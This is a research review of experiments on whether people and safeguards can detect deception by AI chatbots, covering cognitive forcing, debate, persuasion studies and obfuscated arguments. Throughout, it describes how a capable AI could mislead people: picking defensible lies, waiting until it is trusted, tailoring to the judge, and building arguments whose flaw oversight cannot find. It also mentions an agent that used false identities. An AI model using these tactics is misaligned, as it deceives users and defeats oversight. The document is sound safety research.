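The written tasks in the Watchdog experiment are a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think before they can accept an AI's advice. The researchers expected the alerts with mandatory written answers to work best, but people in this group followed the steering more often than those who could dismiss the alert (63.0% versus 53.7%). The difference was not significant, so writing gave no detectable extra protection, but the experiment doesn't show that it made people easier to mislead.

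People in the mandatory group would have had to write roughly 13 answers in a 28-reply conversation, often in response to false alarms. Some may have typed anything to dismiss the dog, since the researchers set no minimum length or quality. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that the writing used up attention people needed to judge the chatbot, but they did not measure attention or effort. One answer at an important decision might work better than a dozen spread over a conversation.

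The better-known successes of cognitive forcing come from experiments in which the AI made mistakes but wasn't trying to mislead. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, Buçinca and others found in 2021 that such interruptions reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But the method doesn't always work, even without deliberate deception. In a 2026 experiment with 373 people, three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments about whether psychiatric patients might be violent. The failure was most pronounced among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Such people were also easier to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

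Someone may notice an ordinary mistake as soon as they stop to examine it. A capable deceiver can choose an argument that survives a quick check, or answer the objection the user thinks of. Success at catching ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence of success at catching deception.

Replacing verdicts with questions, which Danry and colleagues suggested after their headline experiment, has the same limit. In an earlier study from 2023, Danry and others had an AI system frame its assessments as questions, and people became better at recognising sound reasoning than they did with ordinary explanations or no feedback. The study did not test questions from an AI designed to mislead. Such a system could ask leading questions and let people feel that they had reached the wrong conclusion themselves.

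AI Watchdog avoids this problem by having a separate system ask the questions. Its developers warn that this monitor could also steer people, and they want independent auditors to check it.

### Showing the other side

A chatbot can also argue for both answers and leave the decision to the user. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, call these paired arguments contrastive explanations. They gave 80 people, in five groups of 16, claims that were based on Wikipedia articles and written to fool fact-checkers. Half of the claims were true. ChatGPT used relevant Wikipedia passages to explain whether each claim was true, and its verdict was right for 78% of them.

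ChatGPT's wrong verdicts were ordinary errors, not planted deceptions. But for the contrastive version, the researchers asked it to defend both answers to every claim, so one of the two explanations was always written to support the wrong answer. Unlike most tests of safeguards, the experiment also included honest trials, so it is possible to work out when each kind of help would be worth using.

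| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Beats one explanation if the share of wrong verdicts is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 65% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | – |
| Explanations for both answers | 73% | 56% | 40% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 30% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 0% |

Seeing explanations for both sides instead of one raised accuracy by 21 points on the claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly and lowered it by 14 points on the others. Both changes were significant. At ChatGPT's actual error rate of 22%, people would be right about 69% of the time with both explanations, compared with about 76% with one. Accuracy would fall overall because seeing both sides also made people doubt ChatGPT's correct answers, which were more common than its mistakes.

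The 40% threshold is uncertain because the groups were small. Given the variation between participants, it could be anywhere from roughly 15% to 65%. The 40% estimate is still much higher than safeguard B's 6.25%, and not far from the threshold of about 30% for the COVID-19 debates.

Adding Wikipedia passages to a single explanation did not reduce accuracy when the explanation was right. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, but this gain could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), so the 0% threshold should not be taken literally. The main drawback was time, as people took 2.7 minutes per claim with both the passages and the explanation, compared with about one minute with the explanation alone. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were less accurate with both than with the passages alone (43% versus 54%), so a wrong explanation may have misled some of them even when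 they had the source material.

Contrastive explanations helped people partly because ChatGPT could not always argue for the wrong side. It sometimes called a claim true when the researchers had asked for a refutation, which revealed the right answer. People mostly chose the more convincing of the two explanations, but in 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, they said both explanations had pointed to the same answer. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in this experiment, which is now several generations old. A newer model that can argue well for either side would give people fewer such clues.

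## How closely planted deceptions match what capable systems could produce

A more skillful deception might have fooled the people who resisted ChatGPT's wrong arguments in the experiment by Si and colleagues. The same doubt applies to every test in which people resist a planted deception, because resisting a weak deception is little evidence that they would resist a stronger one. It applies much less to tests in which people are misled, since a stronger deception would probably mislead them too. It therefore matters little that GPT-3, which wrote the false explanations for the headline experiments, is long out of date.

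Suppose 60 judges hear the same false argument and none of them believes it. If the argument really convinces a share *p* of such judges, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰,

which drops to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. The experimenter can therefore say with 95% confidence that the argument convinces fewer than about 5% of people like these. That still allows for a lot of victims, since 5% of a million users is 50,000 people. It also covers only this one argument, because the experiment sampled sixty judges but a single deception.

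Testing a different false argument on each judge would help, but not enough. Suppose 1 in 100 of the false arguments a model writes would convince almost anyone, and the rest would convince nobody. An experimenter who drew 60 of them at random would have a 55% chance of drawing none of the convincing ones. A system that wrote 300 drafts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and if it could tell which draft was best, it would use that one. The average success rate in a test can therefore be close to zero even when the best available deception nearly always works.

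The inference from weak models to strong ones has exceptions too. A more capable model may refuse to mislead, as GPT-5.2 usually did when Costello and colleagues told it to promote conspiracy theories. The inference also depends on nothing else changing, but experiments differ from ordinary use in many ways, and some of these differences make people look more gullible than they are.

### Which way the differences push the results

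| Feature | In most tests | Outside the test | Effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | An older or smaller model, or a person | A newer model, perhaps trained to persuade | Understates the danger |
| Choice of lie | The experimenter assigns it | The system picks a claim it can defend | Understates the danger |
| Timing | A fixed point in the session | A moment when the person is trusting or hurried | Understates the danger |
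| Knowledge of the judge | Little or none | Months of past conversations | Probably understates it a little |
| Length of contact | Minutes | Months | Could go either way |
| Form | A false answer, often with false statements | True statements with something left out | Could go either way |
| Frequency | Half of the trials | Perhaps very rare | Understates success per lie, overstates the total |
| Topics | Chosen because people are unsure or easily moved | Anything, including subjects people know well | Overstates the danger |
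| Checking | No outside sources | Search engines, books, other people | Overstates the danger |
| Leaving | People must finish the conversation | People can walk away | Overstates the danger |

When an experimenter assigns a model a false answer to defend, that answer may be hard to defend convincingly. Jones and colleagues give an example of an advisor that could not sustain a coherent argument for its wrong answer. A system with its own aims could tell the truth in such cases and mislead people only when it had a convincing lie. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities without being prompted to.

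Models choose differently when they know something about the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let four language models choose which side of a moral or otherwise contested question to defend. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's usual answer, the model often switched to the judge's side, but it rarely switched without such a description. A judge needs little persuading to accept a falsehood they already want to believe, and an experimenter who assigns answers at random will produce such a match only by chance. The experiment could not show whether switching helped the models persuade the judge, because the actual judge was an AI model instructed to be objective.

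Knowing the judge may help a deceptive system only a little. In the large 2025 study of political persuasion by Hackenburg and others, tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less than the model's training or instructions. But the models had only a few facts about each stranger, so the study may understate how much a system could gain from a long history of private conversations with the judge.

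A system that can choose when to make a misleading argument has further advantages. When Carro and colleagues had debaters speak in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of six pairings of models, probably because nobody got to reply to the last speech. A system could also wait to mislead people until they trusted it because of its good record.

Jones and colleagues point out that short experiments underestimate persuasion if people come to trust an assistant they use often, and overestimate it if people gradually learn where the assistant is unreliable. Their results suggest that which of these happens depends largely on whether people find out the truth afterwards.

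As lies become rarer, people believe a larger share of them but are misled less often overall. If half of the advice is false and people believe 40% of the false advice, they are misled on 200 of every 1,000 questions. If only 1 answer in 200 is false but people believe two thirds of the false answers, they are misled on about 3. The second system does less damage overall, unless it lies mainly on the questions that matter most.

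Omission also makes comparisons difficult. A ban on false statements made the model less persuasive in the conspiracy experiments, so a test with outright lies may exaggerate how far people would move. But a careful judge may catch a false statement. Danry and colleagues describe an imagined assistant that blames vaccine production for the climate crisis and names two industrial processes as the cause. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either emits much greenhouse gas. A reader who looked up the processes would find that vaccine makers use them and might take this as confirmation.

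#### Where tests exaggerate

Experimenters want to see an effect, so they choose material likely to produce one, such as the hard puzzles used by Jones and colleagues. Carro and colleagues' 2026 debate experiment included little-known subjects such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Smith and colleagues chose statements that had worked well before, and they acknowledge that the harmful hidden aims in their experiment may also have inflated the results.

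Whether obscure topics exaggerate the risk of deception depends on how the results will be used. They are a fair test for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor, who will face unfamiliar claims all the time. They are a poor guide to how often an assistant could mislead people about their own jobs or home towns.

The ban on looking things up is harder to defend. Jones and colleagues told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and in their first experiment they excluded one person who admitted consulting outside sources. A search would have settled many of the puzzles, but it might not settle a dispute if the assistant also challenges the source. In the vaccine example, the reader consults a public-health website and the assistant replies that the site's account is incomplete.

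People outside an experiment can also end the conversation. Participants in the DISARM study had to send at least seven messages on a set topic, so someone who distrusted the chatbot after two still had to send at least five more. Smith and colleagues recommend that future studies let participants leave and that researchers record when they do.

No experiment has varied all these features together, so nobody can add up the biases and correct a published success rate for them.

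### When the planted lie is a poor one

Before their main experiment, Smith and colleagues tried the DISARM interface on 12 volunteers, who talked with an early version of the manipulative chatbot. The chatbot was often so blatant that the volunteers recognised its intentions without the interface and saw little reason to read the explanations. The researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main study, partly by having it back off when people resisted.

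If the main study had used the first chatbot, people in its control group might have shifted much less than 15 points. The researchers might then have concluded that people resist manipulation well, or that the alerts hardly help. Either conclusion would have been an artefact of badly written instructions.

The pilot does not show that ordinary users would have seen through the first version. The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks, all had or were studying for a degree, and half used AI assistants daily. A researcher was on a video call with them while they talked to the chatbot, and the early interface included a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. Their comments still led to a better deception, and few published tests mention a comparable check. Researchers who report that people resisted a lie should be able to say how much effort went into improving it.

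#### Models that argue against their own answers

Developers train commercial models to be honest, which can interfere when an experimenter asks them to lie. Carro and colleagues (2026) worried that two debaters trained to be truthful would end up arguing the same position in different words, so they adopted the rule that left one dishonest debater denying that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Honesty training may also have contributed to GPT-4's clumsy lies as a consultant in 2023.

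Carro and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models argue less persuasively against their own beliefs. They defined a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently. They asked each model 300 questions five times, reworded them and asked again, then kept the 145 on which all four models had been consistent. The models debated one another and acted as lone consultants, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, as the judge. In both formats, the models won more often when they argued for an answer they believed.

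If this result holds generally, tests that assign a model a lie underestimate how persuasive a system could be if it had come to believe the falsehood, or if training had made it equally fluent on both sides. But the experiment has a serious weakness, because the judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing, in about 78% of consultancy verdicts and 85% of debate verdicts. Models trained on similar text may well share opinions, so a debater defending its own answer was probably often defending the judge's answer too, and could have won without arguing any better.

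A second finding makes this explanation more plausible. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare arguments that another model had written for and against its own belief, and it rated those against the belief as clearer and more relevant. They suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI. The models may instead have written good arguments for the side that the judge already disliked.

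The experiment used no human judges, and the researchers call their measure of belief relatively weak. The questions also had no answer key, so arguing against a belief did not necessarily mean arguing for a falsehood. Models sometimes refuse to tell planted lies or abandon them halfway through, and for now that is better evidence that honesty training weakens such lies.

### Arguers who outperform human experts

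Some current models persuade better than trained people do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuader argued for one of ten British policy positions, and people rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

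| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They were about one point more persuasive after coaching, a difference that could be due to chance.

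In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more on average than those who had a neutral chat, and those who talked with professional canvassers gave 7 pence more than the neutral group. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

#### Quantity of claims

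The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The restriction changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

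Many debate and consultancy experiments also limit the length of each turn. These limits keep the task manageable for judges but may remove much of what makes a current model more persuasive than a person. In a debate, the limits also restrict the honest side, so lifting them could help or hinder the judge.

People in these conversations were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (*r* = 0.05). Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This does not show that adding false claims changed people's minds, because the researchers did not assign claims at random and the groups differed in other ways.

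These studies show that an experimenter who uses human arguers, even very good ones, no longer tests people against the strongest available persuader. They did not test planted deception, because policy questions have no known correct answers.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This may not matter to a deceiver who needs one immediate decision, but one who wants to make a belief change last would have to keep talking to people.

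### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A longer or more fluent argument still contains a mistake that a well-informed opponent might point out. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a harder case called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but neither can tell which one.

Take the question whether 8,633 is a prime number, one that only 1 and itself divide exactly. It is not, and the honest debater can prove this without finding a factor. If an odd number *n* is prime, then dividing 2 to the power *n* − 1 by *n* always leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime and makes two claims:

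1. No prime number up to 50 divides it.
2. No prime number between 50 and 93 divides it.

If both claims were true, 8,633 would be prime, because any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, here about 92.9. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false, but can't say which without knowing where a factor lies. This is easy to find out for a four-digit number, since there are only 24 primes to try, and the last, 89, divides 8,633. Barnes and Christiano's own example uses a number with more than 600 digits. The remainder test is still quick at that size, but finding a factor is thought to be infeasible.

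The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will miss the mistake 90% of the time and find only correct steps, just as they would in a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect the number example to cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain that the opponent's claims require an enormous search. They were more concerned about the physics problems in their debates between people. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct a similar argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they studied, and nothing obvious distinguished it from an honest one. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so their report shows that the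 problem arises, but not how often such arguments would defeat a competent opponent.

The judge also cannot always ask to see every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation may be short in a form an AI system can follow but far too long to write out in steps a person could judge. In the debate experiments with hidden stories, a short quotation could usually expose a lie, so their good results give little reason for confidence about obfuscated arguments.

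#### Estimates instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, propose a way to spare the honest side the impossible task of finding the false step in an argument. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the debate moves on to that claim.

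Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. These estimates imply one expected false step, so the judge should not accept a conclusion that needs all 100. In a simplified scoring scheme, a prover who disputes an estimate by insisting that the step is certain gains 0.01 if the step is true and loses 0.99 if it is false. If the prover disputes all 100 estimates, the gains and losses cancel out. The prover can expect a net gain only if it knows something that the estimator does not.

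The proof relies on computational indistinguishability, which means that the estimates need not match the truth as long as the prover could not tell the difference with a feasible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than a dishonest one.

The guarantee holds only under certain stability assumptions, roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the verdict on the whole claim. Suppose all 100 steps are true, but the estimator can't confirm this and still gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the conclusion needs every step, the judge will reject a sound argument for the same reason as the unsound one. An argument with several independent lines of evidence could survive such errors, because its conclusion would stand even if a few steps failed.

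Many important arguments may not have that form. A safety case for a machine, for example, can depend on a long chain of steps and fail if any one of them is wrong. The theorem also applies only to debaters who play well. It does not establish that training would produce such debaters or that people could reliably judge the final small claims.

### What experimenters may do to participants

Some of the gap between tests and real deception is deliberate. Smith and colleagues note that researchers must avoid manipulation that could cause lasting harm, and they measured short-term changes in belief rather than whether people acted on bad advice. An experiment in which a chatbot talked people out of medical treatment or into losing their savings would be unethical.

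Asking for consent can also weaken the deception. Jones and colleagues told participants on the consent form that the study involved some deception. People who have just read this may be more suspicious than people opening a familiar app, in which case the experiment underestimates the danger.

Researchers who convince someone of a falsehood have to correct it, usually within the hour, which limits what they can learn about how long false beliefs last. Hackenburg and colleagues could wait ten months before asking people for their views on British policy because holding one view or another does no obvious harm.

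Hackenburg and colleagues released 24 example conversations and the data behind their results, but not the remaining transcripts. Those contain personal data, and transcripts marked with how far each person's views moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. Withholding them is a sensible precaution, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check how the strongest arguments worked or to build a test around them.

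### A more demanding test

A more demanding test would let the model decide when to mislead and about what, in a setting where mistakes do little harm. Participants might manage an invented company for several weeks, with the model as their advisor, and earn a small bonus for good decisions. They could consult documents, search for information, ask for a second opinion or stop using the advisor. The experimenter would still need an answer key and a comparison group whose advisor was equally capable but always honest.

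Researchers should optimise the honest and deceptive arguments equally. If a model has practised only deception, comparing its lies with its honest advice measures the effect of practice more than the effect of truth. Researchers should also retest the most successful deception on new people and report that result alongside the average. If 50 arguments each convince 20% of people and researchers try each on 20 judges, the top-scoring argument will usually appear to convince 40% or more. Researchers would need a fresh group of judges to find out that it is no better than the rest.

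Such a test would need many more verdicts if lies were realistically rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a safeguard cuts the success rate of deception from 40% to 30%, researchers need about 350 lies in each group, even if every verdict is independent. That takes 700 verdicts per group if half of the advice is false and 7,000 if 5% is. A smaller study could vary the rate of lies between groups, for example 50%, 20% and 5%, and see whether people become easier to fool as lies become rarer.

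Testing a safeguard against several arguers of increasing strength would be more informative than testing it against one. If it works equally well against each of them, there is some reason to expect it to work against a slightly stronger arguer. But if its benefit shrinks at every step, a good result against the weakest arguer is no reason to expect the same against stronger ones. Khan and colleagues plotted how results changed with arguer strength for AI judges, but a supervisor would need the same curves for people.

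Obfuscated arguments need a separate trial. Researchers would pair each one with a sound argument of the same length and complexity, then give independent experts several days to find the flaw and an opponent the usual few minutes. If the experts found the flaw and the opponent did not, more time or better tools might be enough to protect the judge. If the experts could not tell the two arguments apart either, a warning or a second opinion would be unlikely to help.
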